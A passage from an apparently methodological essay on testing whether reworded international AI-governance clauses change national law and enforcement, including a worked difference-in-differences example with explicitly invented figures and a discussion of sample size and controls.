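National strategies are a poor measure of national practice because they are too easy to produce. Better measures are whether a law in force requires the conduct described in the clause, whether an authority has the power and staff to check compliance, and whether it has ever used that power. Each measure should be reported separately, because a country may do well on the first and badly on the others.

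The study would also need to cover many years. The EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to a published law, and some of its duties will apply only seven years after the proposal. Researchers should record national practice every year from four years before the rewording until at least five years after it. The earlier years matter as much as the later ones because they show whether policy was already changing, as it was before countries signed Article VIII. Researchers should date both international texts and laws by their first public draft. Otherwise, a law drafted before the rewording but passed after it will look like a response to it.

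The controls should include income, the size of the AI industry, the type of government, changes of government, serious incidents, and how much AI companies sell in the EU, since EU law may influence the companies' home countries. Without a control for serious incidents, the 2026 White House accord could be mistaken for a delayed response to a summit declaration.

The calculation itself is simple. The invented figures below give the share of countries with a binding rule on each subject.

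| Group | Edited clause, before | Edited clause, after | Unedited clause, before | Unedited clause, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherents | 10% | 30% | 40% | 48% |
| Similar non-adherents | 10% | 22% | 40% | 45% |

Rules on the edited subject spread by 20 points among adherents and by 12 among the others, a difference of 8. But rules on the unedited subject also spread slightly more among adherents, by 8 points compared with 5. Subtracting that difference of 3 leaves 5 points that might be due to the new wording, rather than the 20 that a before-and-after comparison of adherents alone would suggest.

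An effect that small would be very hard to detect with so few countries. Simmons and Hopkins had more than 40 matched signatories, and their estimate still had a margin of about 20 points either way. A study of two dozen cases could find a large effect or rule one out, but a result near zero would not rule out a modest effect. Studying more clauses would help somewhat, but less than studying more countries, because a government that dislikes regulation will tend to ignore every clause.

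Researchers can also use the September 2026 call for mandatory testing to write down predictions before anyone knows the outcome. If wording predicts practice, signatories should be more likely than comparable non-signatories to require testing before release by, say, 2030. Researchers would first have to exclude governments that were already drafting such a law when they signed. They would also have to be careful when comparing Germany, which signed, with France, which did not, because the same EU law applies in both.
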